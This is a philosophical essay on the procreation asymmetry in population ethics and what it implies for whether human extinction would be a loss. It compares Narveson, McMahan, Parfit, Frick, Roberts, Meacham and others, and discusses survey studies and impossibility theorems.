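# The procreation asymmetry and whether human extinction would be a great loss

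## What is the procreation asymmetry, and why does it weaken the case for preventing extinction?

The procreation asymmetry is a claim in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. The claim is that we have reason not to create people whose lives would be bad, but no reason to create people just because their lives would be good. For example, a couple who know that any child of theirs would live in constant pain have a strong reason not to conceive. But a couple who know their child would be happy, and simply don't want one, seem to do nothing wrong by staying childless.

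Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later lives, of which there could be an enormous number. Many philosophers think the loss of these future lives is the main reason to prevent extinction, but if the asymmetry is true, it may not be a reason at all.

### Good lives, bad lives and two forms of the claim

In this debate, a life is good, or worth living, if its welfare over the whole lifetime is above zero, and bad if it is below zero. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, describe a life at exactly zero as containing either nothing good or bad for the person living it, or equal amounts of both. A good life can therefore include a lot of misery, as long as the good in it outweighs the bad.

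The procreation asymmetry is the claim that, all else equal, there is a reason not to create a miserable child but no reason to create a happy one. "All else equal" sets aside effects on other people. A new child may delight her grandparents or pay for their pensions, and nobody denies that these are reasons to have her. The dispute is over whether her own happiness is also a reason.

Philosophers state the asymmetry in two forms. The first is about which outcome is better. Chappell and colleagues define it as the view that creating people with negative welfare is bad, while creating people with positive welfare is not good. The second is about what we have reason to do, and Frick (2014) defends it in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. Someone might accept the second without the first, thinking that a world with more happy people is better but that nobody has a reason to create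 it. On that view, extinction could be a worse outcome, though the lost happiness would give nobody a reason to prevent it.

The main rival is totalism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, no matter who has it. On this view, a population's value is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare, so 100 people at level 10 are exactly as good as 200 people at level 5. For a totalist, adding a happy person improves the world in the same way as making an existing person happier. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer accepts that we have about as much reason to fill other planets with trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

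Totalism implies that for any world of flourishing people, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living, provided it contains enough people. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, and it is one reason philosophers keep looking for an alternative. Many have looked among person-affecting views, which judge outcomes or acts by how they affect particular people.

### Narveson's argument

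The modern debate began with a defence of utilitarianism. Critics had complained that utilitarians must want us to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeds their misery. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that this misread the classical utilitarians, who wanted everyone to be as happy as possible. He took their view to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which doesn't require us to create more people.

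He then asks whose happiness goes up when a happy child is born. Side effects aside, the existing population is as happy as before. The child isn't happier than before either, since she didn't exist before. Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of Fervians is about to rise because a city of blissful Martians will join the kingdom. The average does go up, but no existing Fervian is better off. He thinks it is misleading in the same way to argue that a happy birth increases the general happiness.

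If birth can't make a happy child better off, it can't make a miserable child worse off either, as Narveson admits. He therefore needs a different argument for why it is wrong to have a miserable child. Duties, he says, are applications of general rules, such as "for any person, if that person is suffering, relieve it". People can comply with such a rule either by treating others as it requires or by having no one around to whom it applies, but they break it only if there is a real person whom they fail to treat as it requires. A couple who don't have a happy child have therefore failed nobody, while a couple who knowingly have a miserable child have created someone whose suffering they could have prevented.

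This argument explains why a rule about how to treat people can't oblige anyone to create them, but not why creating people should be objectionable only when their lives would be bad. If we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, a couple would break it by having a fairly happy child, since hardly any child will be as happy as possible. Narveson notices this and concludes that there is no such duty. So which births are forbidden depends on which duties one starts with, and he starts with duties about misery.

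On the last page he turns to the human race. J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, had admitted that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy ones. Narveson replies that this is a matter of taste, and says the same of preferring a universe with people to one without. We may well have that preference, but it isn't a moral one. He argues that duties arise once there are people to have them towards, and that we have no duty to create new ones. He allows one possible exception, where the existing population would suffer unless it grew.

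Narveson (1973), in *Moral problems of population*, wrote the line that became the position's slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005) calls the thought behind it the intuition of neutrality, and suspects it is the most common intuition people have about new lives. Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, asked whether there is a basic obligation to perpetuate the species. He found none in contractualism or libertarianism, because people who never exist can neither join a contract nor hold rights against us.

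Narveson later gave up utilitarianism and softened his view. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he asks whether the prospect of a happy life is a good reason to have a child, and answers "of course!" He still denies that the child receives a benefit and that anyone has a duty to procreate, but he no longer makes the stronger claim that a child's expected happiness is no reason to have it.

### McMahan's name for it, and his doubts

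Jeff McMahan named the asymmetry while questioning it in *Problems of Population Theory* (McMahan, 1981), a review of a collection of essays to which Narveson had contributed. He agreed that common sense favours the asymmetry, but thought that Narveson's premises yielded only half of it. If conception can be neither good nor bad for the child, then a child's future happiness is no reason to conceive it, but its future misery is no reason against conceiving it either.

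McMahan suggests a repair on Narveson's behalf. Narveson could concede that conception can be a benefit or a harm, but hold that an act is worse for people only if it is worse for some actual person, present or future. Conceiving a miserable child meets this condition because the child will exist and can complain, but failing to conceive a happy child does not, because that child will never exist.

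The repaired view implies both halves of the asymmetry, but it runs into the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman has a temporary condition that would leave any child she conceives now with a handicap. If she waits, she will have a healthy child, but a different one. If she doesn't wait, and her child has a handicap but a life well worth living, that child has no complaint, because it would never have existed had she waited. So the repaired view doesn't imply that she should wait, though most people think she should.

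The same holds on a large scale. A policy that lowers the quality of life two centuries from now will also change who meets whom and when they conceive, so the people living then would not have existed under a better policy. They therefore can't say the policy that was chosen made them worse off.

Jonathan Bennett, another contributor, had proposed a rule with the same structure, and McMahan rejects it for the same reason. He says this leaves the asymmetry "unsupported". He also raises a dilemma that has shaped later debate. Every child will suffer to some extent. If the good things in her life can't count at all, only the suffering counts, and having any child is wrong, other things being equal. If the good things can count enough to cancel the suffering, why should they stop counting once they have cancelled it? McMahan thinks they should also count in favour of having her. He did not adopt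 totalism, however, because he found the repugnant conclusion as hard to accept as anyone did. Defenders of the asymmetry have since developed replies to him.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit, who coined the phrase "repugnant conclusion", also did more than any other philosopher to make extinction look like a special kind of disaster. In the closing chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit asks which of the two differences is larger. He expected most people to say the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was very much larger.

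With about eight billion people alive today, the 99% war would kill some 7.9 billion, and the total war would kill 80 million more. If only deaths mattered, the difference between the two wars would be 99 times smaller than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was larger, so his judgement depends on what the survivors would make possible. The Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of its history might still be ahead.

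Parfit (2017) repeated this reason late in life, pointing to what our successors could achieve here and elsewhere in the galaxy. He contrasted it with the principle that an act can't be wrong if it would be worse for no one, which would permit us all to stop having children and end human history. He believed this principle was "deeply mistaken", but conceded that it isn't obviously so, because we may doubt that anything could be bad if it would be bad for nobody.

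"Extinction" can mean the process of going extinct, including the deaths, pain and fear, or the state of being extinct, in which there are no later generations. Writers on the ethics of extinction distinguish three positions by how they judge that state. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct. On further-loss views, being extinct is bad as well. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than carrying on, though most people who hold these views would still regard a violent end as terrible.

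The clearest test is a case without violence, in which everybody freely decides not to have children and the last generation dies in comfortable old age. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to propagate "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Narveson would see nothing wrong with it unless the shrinking population suffered from a lack of younger people. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends a position close to Narveson's. It holds that extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist.

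The happy-child half of the asymmetry implies that the missing welfare of people who never come to exist doesn't count as a further loss from extinction. Other losses could still count, so someone could accept this half and still mourn the end of science or music.

### The totalist sum

Longtermists hold that the most important effects of our actions are often those on the far future. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord developed the case for judging extinction mainly by these effects, and *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) sets out that case in a form that is easy to check.

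They begin by estimating the number of future people. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which gives 10^17 people, and 0.1% of that is an expected 10^14, or a hundred trillion. They intend this estimate to be cautious, so it leaves out settling space. Less cautious estimates are much larger. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gets 10^58 by counting digital people run on computers across the reachable universe.

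The moral premise is that all the consequences of our actions matter equally, whenever they occur. Greaves and colleagues then take an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplied by 10^14 people, that reduction is equivalent to saving 50 million lives, at $400 each.

They do the same for artificial intelligence. If £1 billion of grants lowered by 0.001% the chance of an AI catastrophe that left the future nearly worthless, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. On the figures they use, the best short-term charities save about four lives for that money.

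Greaves and colleagues focus on AI because of its influence and staying power. Systems more capable than we are could make the important decisions, and they could outlast any particular machine because their code can be copied. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten. The estimate is a considered judgement rather than a measured frequency, and "existential catastrophe" includes permanent ruin as well as extinction. Even so, it is a hundred thousand times the asteroid figure.

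The premise about time matters less to this argument than it may seem, because a defender of the asymmetry can agree that torture in a hundred years is as bad as torture in ten. They would dispute the phrase "saving 50 million lives", which equates creating people with rescuing them. Nearly all of those 50 million are people who would come into existence if humanity survived, not people who are in danger.

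A single calculation brings out how much depends on this. Suppose that a future of 10^20 good lives is possible, and that we can cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion:

- For a totalist, the cut is worth 10^20 × 10^-9 = 10^11 lives, more than twelve times the number of people now alive.
- If the asymmetry holds, those lives drop out of the sum. What remains is the benefit to people who exist anyway, and one billionth of eight billion is eight lives.

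When McMahan defined the asymmetry, he allowed that a good life might give "no (or only a relatively weak)" reason to create it, as though the difference were minor. With numbers this large, the difference matters a great deal. If each good future life counts for a millionth of a present one, the cut in risk is still worth 100,000 lives, compared with eight if future lives count for nothing. The asymmetry therefore undermines the totalist sum only if the reason to create good lives is zero or extremely close to it.

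Greaves and colleagues accept that, on a person-affecting view, extinction "would not be so bad" and might even be good. They think longtermism still holds, because we can also affect how well the future goes if humanity survives.

### What most people think

Defenders of the asymmetry often appeal to its being intuitive, but in 2020 the economist Dean Spears published experiments suggesting that people don't share the intuition. According to Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, participants read about a happy family with two children, whose parents can't decide whether to have a third. They then classified facts about the possible child as an ethical reason for having it, a reason against, or irrelevant.

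In two samples, of 232 and 186 people, about 74% and 75% counted an especially happy life as a reason for creating a person and an especially unhappy life as a reason against. Only 12.5% and 15.1% gave answers that matched the asymmetry, treating the happy life as irrelevant and the unhappy one as a reason against.

Aaron thinks the study can't support that conclusion. Some participants may have been thinking of the joy a happy child would bring her family, and others may have been influenced by religious belief. The parents are also undecided, presumably because they are worried about something, and learning that the child will be happy could remove the worry without being a reason to have her. Or her happiness might weaken the reasons against having her without adding a reason in favour. Participants who thought either of these things could only tick "reason in favour".

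He also notes that two further studies told people the child's quality of life on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). In these studies, at most about 47% counted even the best life in favour of having the child.

The worry about benefits to the family looks weak. In one of the later studies, Spears told some participants that everyone else would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference to their judgements. Aaron's reply, that the parents in the story might not know this, seems strained. The missing box is a more serious problem, and it could well have inflated the 74%. But it isn't evidence that most people hold the asymmetry, and even 47% is a lot of support for a view supposedly foreign to common sense.

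In *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues studied judgments about outcomes instead of parental decisions, in a series of experiments with a total of 5,776 participants. Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. But they gave more weight to suffering, judging a population good on balance only if it had more happy than unhappy people. This is a kind of asymmetry, but a much milder one than Narveson's.

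People who value new happy lives mostly don't side with Parfit about extinction, though one might expect them to. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put versions of his comparison to 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students. Participants thought extinction should be prevented, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors for recovery.

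More people found extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal other than humans, when the extinction involved less direct harm, when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, or when extinction meant losing a utopian future. This suggests that people asked about a catastrophe think first of those who die. Their usual answer to Parfit is therefore poor evidence that they see no loss in future generations never existing.

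## Can the asymmetry be defended without contradiction?

Broome, who gave the intuition of neutrality its name, also gave the simplest argument that it is incoherent. Take three outcomes:

- Ann exists at level 5, and nobody else exists.
- Ann exists at 5 and Ben at 5.
- Ann exists at 5 and Ben at 6.

Suppose that adding a person with a good life leaves an outcome exactly as good as before. Then the second and third outcomes, which both add Ben, are each as good as the first, and therefore as good as each other. But the third is better than the second, since it is better for Ben and no worse for Ann.

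The usual way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that "neutral" means "equally good". It might be that neither a career in law nor a career in music is better, and that a small rise in the lawyer's salary wouldn't make law better. If the two careers had been equally good, the rise would have made law better. So there seem to be pairs where neither option is better and they aren't equal either. If Ben's existence is neutral in this sense, Ann alone is neither better than, worse than nor equal to Ann with Ben, whether Ben is at 5 or 6, and Ann with Ben at 6 can still be better than Ann with Ben at 5. Broome thinks this kind of neutrality causes problems when it combines with other goods and bads, which matters most for extinction.

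If any two outcomes must be equally good or one must be better than the other, Frick argues, the asymmetry implies that creating nobody is better than creating any happy child. Creating a very happy child is better than creating a moderately happy one, and under the asymmetry, creating nobody is no worse than creating the very happy child. Creating nobody must then be better than creating the moderately happy child. The same reasoning applies to every happy child, because we can always imagine a happier one.

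A second way to avoid the contradiction, which Roberts adopts, is to let the ranking of two outcomes depend on what else is possible. If the only alternative is Ann alone, adding Ben at 5 makes things neither better nor worse. But if Ben could have had 6, adding him at 5 is worse than either adding him at 6 or not adding him, and those two outcomes are equally good. This approach requires rejecting the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that a third option can't change how two others compare. Most economists and many philosophers take that principle for granted.

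### Three defences and four choices

Roberts's view, variabilism, holds that some of people's losses count morally and others don't. Christopher Meacham argues in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012) that we should minimise harm, which he measures in an unusual way. Frick holds that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence. The table gives each view's verdicts when nobody else is affected.

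| Choice | Variabilism | Harm minimisation | Conditional reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one, or Ben at -5 | No one | No one | No one |
| No one, or Ben at +5 | Either | Either | Either |
| No one, Ben at +1, or Ben at +6 | No one, or Ben at +6 | No one, or Ben at +6 | If Ben, then at +6 |
| Ann at 4, or Bob at 8 | Either | Bob | Bob |

All three imply both halves of the asymmetry, as the first two rows show. They differ on the non-identity problem, which is in the last row.

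### Roberts: which losses count

Parfit considered and rejected an explanation of the asymmetry that counts only the people who ever live. Frick illustrates the problem with a case in which we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. On this explanation, only the child we create counts, and things would have been better for that child if we had created the other. The explanation therefore implies that whichever child we create, we act wrongly, but surely we should create J.

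Roberts avoids this by holding that everyone matters, including people who never exist, but that only some of their losses count. A person has a loss in an outcome if some available alternative would have been better for her. The loss counts against that outcome only if she exists in it.

Unlike many philosophers, Roberts thinks that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. If we create Ben at -5, he therefore has a loss, and it counts because he exists in that outcome. If we don't create a Ben who would have been at +5, he also has a loss, but it doesn't count because he never exists in that outcome. If we have Ann at 4 instead of the happier Bob, Ann has no loss, since she could not have had more, and Bob's loss doesn't count because he never exists. So Roberts's view gives no reason against having Ann. Roberts has questioned whether choosing the less happy child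 is really wrong, but according to *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (Aaron 2022), she later conceded that her approach doesn't fit our intuitions about some cases of this kind.

McMahan's main objection, an argument from parity, is that if a child's future misery is a reason not to create it, its future happiness should, by the same reasoning, be a reason to create it. He supports this with a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone now alive better off but also infertile, making them the last generation. In Roberts's version, existing people's wellbeing rises from 8 to 10, and a great many later people who would have lived at 10 never exist. McMahan thinks it would be worse if everyone took the pill. Since taking it is better for everyone who exists, he concludes that it must be worse because of the people who never will exist, and that they matter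 for their own sakes.

Roberts grants nearly all of this, including that possible people matter and that a happy life would benefit them. But it doesn't follow that every loss they have matters, and McMahan needs that extra premise. The two children differ in that the miserable child exists in the outcome where she has her loss, while the happy child doesn't exist in the outcome where she has hers.

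Frick thinks this only restates the asymmetry. Someone who rejects the asymmetry will ask why gains shouldn't count wherever the person who has them exists, and in 2011 Roberts's answer was more or less that counting them wouldn't produce the asymmetry. Her newer paper offers an example instead. Suppose you are holding a kitten and leave it to suffer. Roberts thinks you couldn't make up for this by creating any number of happy kittens. I agree that making up for it this way sounds wrong, but someone who thinks we have a weak reason to create happy animals can agree too, because we don't usually think that helping some excuses mistreating others. The example shows that creating is a poor substitute for rescuing, which is less than Roberts needs.

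McMahan's second argument concerns a distant planet that we could populate with a vast number of people. Most would have good lives, but a smaller number would certainly have bad ones. If the good lives count for nothing, the bad lives seem to make populating the planet wrong. Roberts replies that we should consider the choice from the position of each possible person. For each of them, existence is a gamble with very good odds, and we accept such gambles on behalf of our own children. She concludes that populating the planet is permissible, but she also holds that the resulting world, with its miserable minority, is worse than an empty planet. These two claims fit together oddly, because we know in advance that populating the planet will produce the worse world.

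### Meacham: matching people across outcomes

On Meacham's view, the harm a person suffers in an outcome is the gap between her welfare there and the highest welfare she has in any available outcome. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome has zero welfare there and suffers no harm. We should choose an outcome with the smallest total harm. Suppose we can create no one, create Ben with welfare +1, or create Ben with welfare +6. The total harms are 0, 5 and 0.

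So far this gives the same answers as Roberts's view, including the wrong one about Ann and Bob. Meacham changes that answer by matching people across outcomes. He matches anyone who exists in both outcomes with herself, then pairs off the remaining people one to one until one side runs out, which is what "saturating" means. If several pairings are possible, he uses the one that makes the harm smallest. Ann's counterpart is therefore Bob, and her harm is measured against his 8. Having Ann involves a harm of 4 and having Bob involves none, so we should have Bob.

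This is neat, but Ann could never have had Bob's life. If we say she was harmed because somebody else would have been happier, we give up the ordinary idea of harm that made person-affecting views attractive.

Meacham's view also seems to give the wrong answer in some cases that don't involve counterparts. Suppose Zoe exists, and we can leave her alone at 100, add Ben at 50 without affecting her, or add Ben at 100 and reduce Zoe to 40. The total harms are 0, 50 and 60, so the view forbids having Ben. If the third option disappears, having Ben at 50 becomes permissible. It is hard to see why an option that nobody ought to take should make an otherwise harmless birth wrong. Or suppose we can create nobody, create Ann at 100 and Ben at 99, or create Ann at 99 and Ben at 100. The harms are 0, 1 and 1. The view then forbids creating two people with superb lives, because in either case one of them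 could have had one unit more if the other had one unit less.

A defender can point to the third row of the table. Having Ben at +1 is fine when the alternative is no one and wrong when he could have had +6, so anyone who accepts those verdicts already thinks an extra option can make a birth wrong. This reply has some force, but raising Ben from +1 to +6 makes nobody worse off. A better reply is to ignore alternatives that are themselves impermissible, as Roberts does in a relaxed version of her view. This handles Zoe's case, but it is circular in the case of the two superb lives, because whether we may ignore one arrangement depends on whether the other is permissible.

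### Frick: reasons that depend on someone existing

Totalists treat happiness as something to produce, and people as the places where it occurs. Frick argues instead that people's happiness matters because people matter, so if a person never exists, there is nobody for whose sake we could regret the missing happiness. He argues that promises work in a similar way, since we have a reason not to make a promise we will break, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them.

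He states this as a principle about conditional reasons. A prospective parent has a moral reason to ensure that, if she creates a person, that person has a life worth living. The reason applies to the whole "if ... then" statement (philosophers call this "wide scope"), so she has it before she creates anyone. If she acquired it only on creating the child, it would come too late to count against creating a miserable one. She can comply either by having no child or by having one whose life is worth living.

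Two rules of inference, adapted from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, tell her what to do in particular cases:

- If she can no longer avoid creating the child, she has a reason to make its life worth living.
- If she can't make its life worth living, she has a reason not to create it.

The second rule gives us a reason not to have a miserable child, but neither rule gives us a reason to have a happy one. In the case of Ann and Bob, Frick adds that if we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create the person whose life will go better. This is a reason to have Bob rather than Ann, but not a reason to have Bob rather than nobody.

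Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, presents the result as a middle way between totalism and narrower person-affecting views. His defence of the asymmetry is probably the most admired, and it has drawn the most criticism. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think it more plausible than earlier attempts but argue that it rests on a further asymmetry which he never explains. For one thing, the fact that one principle yields no reason to have a happy child doesn't show that there is no such reason, since other principles might supply one.

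Their deeper objection concerns the miserable child. If we rightly decide not to create her, she never exists, yet we had a reason, for her sake, not to create her. So a reason can concern a person without depending on her existing, and Frick must explain why our reasons to make people happy should depend on it. He answers that we must distinguish the world we are in from the world the reason is about. She would exist in the world we are avoiding, and her misery there gives us a reason here. Chappell replies that a happy child would likewise exist in the world we could bring about, so her happiness there could give us a reason here. I can't find anything in Frick's account that blocks this reply. He acknowledges that he needs an independent argument for the happy-child half of the asymmetry to avoid begging the question, and this account was supposed to provide it.

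The analogy with promises doesn't fill the gap. Aaron imagines that you are going to bring a friend some cookies, and could either promise to do so beforehand or simply turn up with them. The promise usually adds nothing good, so even someone who thinks we should produce as much good as possible sees no reason to make it. A happy life, by contrast, contains something good for someone. Chappell adds that if breaking promises is bad and keeping them is merely neutral, a view that models people on promises treats a human life as something that can go wrong but can't be worth having for its own sake.

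Frick supports his treatment of Ann and Bob with an example from employment. If two people could do a job, he thinks we have a reason to hire the one whose pay would be more adequate, even if the total good done is the same. Aaron imagines two graphic designers, one of whom would take home $4,000 and the other $5,000, because their countries tax income differently. Both sums are clearly adequate, and both designers would buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first country and $3,000 in the second, so neither gains more from the job. It no longer seems to matter which of them we hire, although the second would take home more.

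Aaron (2023) defends the asymmetry in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*. He suggests that we have reasons to prevent what is bad for people but none to promote what is good, and that it is a misfortune for a life to fall short of what human lives can be. Someone who dies at thirty after a happy life suffers more of this misfortune than someone who dies at seventy after a happier one, so we should create the second person rather than the first. This gives the right verdict about Bob without assuming that Ann could have had his life. But nearly every life falls short in this way. If that is bad, and we have reasons only to prevent what is bad, there would seem to be a reason against nearly every birth.

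### Arrhenius's theorem

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of conditions, each of which looks hard to deny. One of them can be illustrated with four outcomes:

- A: 1,000 people at 100.
- B: the same 1,000 people at 101, and a million others at 1.
- C: all 1,001,000 of them at 2.
- D: all 1,001,000 of them at 3.

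It has four conditions, plus the assumption that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

- **Quality.** Some population of people with very good lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose A is such a population. Then A is at least as good as D.
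- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and in one of them everyone is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that one is better. So D is better than C.
- **Inequality aversion.** If enough badly off people gain, it is at least as good to bring a better-off minority down to the same low level as them. So C is at least as good as B.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with good lives does not make things worse. So B is not worse than A.

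The first three conditions imply that A is better than B, but the fourth implies that it isn't. This contradiction doesn't depend on assuming that any two outcomes are either equally good or one is better. So it can't be avoided with the reply to Broome's argument that a neutral addition makes an outcome neither better, worse nor equally good.

The theorem is as much a problem for totalists. They accept the last three conditions but reject quality, and so accept the repugnant conclusion. On their view, D is by far the best of the four outcomes because it contains about thirty times as much welfare as A. A defender of the asymmetry can accept all four conditions by comparing outcomes two at a time and counting only gains and losses to people who exist in both. But the resulting ranking is circular, since B is better than A, C is better than B, D is better than C, and A is better than D.

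A similar problem arises even if we talk only about what we ought to do, so that there is no ranking to go in a circle. Arrhenius has recast conditions of this sort as claims about which choices are permissible. Suppose all four outcomes are available. C is wrong, because D is better for everyone. If B were permissible, C would be too, so B is wrong. If A were permissible, B would be too, so A is wrong. And if D were permissible, A would be too, so D is also wrong, which leaves no permissible choice.

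A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this problem by giving up dominance addition. On Meacham's view, the total harm is 1,000 in A, 2,000,000 in B, 1,099,000 in C and 98,000 in D, so only A is permissible. B is better than A for the original thousand people, but it leaves a million people at welfare 1 who could have had 3. Roberts reaches a similar conclusion about a smaller case, in which one person could exist alone at 10, the same person could exist at 12 with a second person at 1, or both could exist at 5. She thinks the first outcome is at least as good as the second, because the second person's low welfare was avoidable.

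In that example, giving up dominance addition seems quite reasonable to me. Giving it up is harder to accept in a case from Thornley's *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. We can create Amy at welfare level 1, or Amy and Bobby both at 49, or Bobby alone at 100. Under the philosopher Joe Horton's theory, an act is wrong if someone who exists can reasonably object to it. The theory permits the first and third options but forbids the second. Bobby can object to being at 49 when he could have had 100. Amy can't object to being at 1, because the only option better for her is one Bobby can object to. So the theory permits creating Amy with a life barely worth living, but forbids creating her with a much better life alongside someone just as happy.

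Abelard Podgorski has proposed a different theory of complaints, and Thornley finds the opposite fault with it. Suppose we must choose between Amy at welfare 100 and Amy at 0 with Bobby at 2. On Podgorski's theory, only the first is permissible. But if we could also create Bobby alone at 1, the second becomes permissible. The theory then lets us make Amy's life far worse because we could have made Bobby's slightly worse.

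Other philosophers hold that whether an act is right depends on whether the agent actually chooses it. Kaczmarek and Campbell (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, argue that on every existing theory of this type, the mere presence of impermissible options can oblige people to have happy children, even when this leaves them worse off. They also consider two new theories that avoid this result, but find that both sometimes permit creating miserable people. The asymmetry can therefore be stated without contradiction, but nobody has yet built a full theory of what we ought to do that includes it and avoids verdicts most of the asymmetry's supporters would reject. Totalists also face an unwelcome verdict, since they have to prefer D to A.

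## If the asymmetry holds, is human extinction a gain, a loss or neither?

The human future resembles McMahan's distant planet, where most people would have good lives and a minority would have bad ones. However well things go, some future people will be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them, and everyone else's happiness is no reason to create anyone, it seems we should stop having children and let the human race end.

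### A few bad lives in a good future

The best-known version of the argument is in Nils Holtug's *Person-affecting Moralities* (2004), and Knutsson (2015) examines it. The last few people on Earth can either repopulate it or have no children, and they will be equally happy either way. If they repopulate it, perhaps one in every 100,000 of their descendants would be miserable. Holtug argues that, given the asymmetry, it would be better if they had no children. He found this conclusion hard to believe, so he meant it as an objection to the asymmetry. R. I. Sikora discussed a similar case in 1978.

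The argument reverses the totalist conclusion and makes extinction a gain. If one in 100,000 people is miserable in a future of 10^14 people, there will be a billion miserable lives, and the happy lives don't offset them. Meacham's harm minimisation also favours extinction, since a painless extinction involves no harm, while a single descendant with a welfare of -1 involves a harm of 1.

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that the asymmetry alone doesn't lead there. He compares three outcomes:

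- Ann exists at level 5, and nobody else exists.
- Ann exists at 5, with Ben and Cal at 1 each.
- Ann exists at 5, with Ben at -1 and Cal at 5.

The third outcome seems better than the second, since the same people exist and Cal gains more than Ben loses. Under neutrality, the first outcome, Ann alone, is not better than the second, which only adds two people with good lives. If the first were better than the third, it would also have to be better than the second. So Ann alone is not better than Ann with a miserable Ben and a happy Cal.

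The reasoning extends to odds like Holtug's. Suppose one group has 100,000 people at welfare level 1, and another has 99,999 people at 5 and one at -100. Compared with the first group, the 99,999 gain 399,996 units in total and the remaining person loses 101. Anyone who thinks the second group is better off overall has to accept that adding it to the world doesn't make things worse. But philosophers who give suffering priority over happiness may deny that any gain to the others could make up for one person's misery, and Mogensen's reply won't persuade those who do.

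Holtug's argument also depends on the premise that combining something bad with something neutral always makes things worse, which Frick calls the decomposition principle. This follows from arithmetic only if "neutral" means "worth exactly zero". In the earlier example of the two careers, switching from music to law is neutral in a looser sense, and a small pay cut is bad, but law with slightly lower pay needn't be worse than music.

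Broome had already shown that defenders of neutrality must give up the decomposition principle. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Ann lives alone at welfare level 5, Ann lives at 5 and Ben at 1, or both live at 4. The third is better than the second because it is more equal and has a higher total. If adding Ben is neutral, the second is no worse than the first. The third is then no worse than the first either, even though Ann has lost a unit and a neutral addition should not make up for her loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it can "swallow up bad things and neutralize them", and he took this as a reason to reject neutrality. Frick and others instead reject the decomposition principle, which Holtug's argument needs as a premise.

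### Neutrality swallows good things too

There is a price for this reply. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that greedy neutrality can cancel goods as easily as bads:

- Ann exists at 5, and nobody else exists.
- Ann exists at 6 and Ben at 1.
- Ann exists at 5 and Ben at 5.

Again, the third outcome is better than the second, because Ann and Ben are equally well off and the total is 10 rather than 7. But the third is no better than the first, because it adds only Ben's good life. So the second can't be better than the first, even though Ann gains a unit and Ben is glad to be alive.

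Ann can stand for everyone alive today and Ben for all later generations. Ann's sixth unit can be anything else that comes with survival, such as great art or the completion of long projects. The first outcome is then extinction and the second is survival, so survival is no better than extinction. This brings the defender of the asymmetry close to Roberts's verdict that extinction is neither better nor worse, other things equal, but here the verdict holds even though other things aren't equal.

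The sixth unit could be the years that living people would lose in a catastrophe. If eight billion people each lost 10 units by dying early, the total loss would be 80 billion units. Raising 10^14 later people from 1 to 2 would outweigh that loss more than a thousand times over. Someone who accepts both trade-offs of that kind and greedy neutrality can't say that the catastrophe would make the world worse. Narveson wanted to set new people aside so that we could attend to the people we have. Broome objects that greedy neutrality never lets us set new people aside, because their existence may cancel whatever happens to everyone else.

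Frick has since tried to reduce the problem by letting the ranking depend on the options available. If the only choice is between Ann alone at 5 and both people at 4, he now says that Ann alone is better, since everyone in the second outcome is worse off than everyone in the first. Mogensen objects that such outcomes could also arise without anyone choosing them, and that it is hard to see why the ranking should change when someone does choose. A simpler solution is to treat the asymmetry only as a claim about what we have reason to do. We would then have a strong reason to save living people from a catastrophe even if nobody could rank the outcomes.

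### Benatar's case against existence

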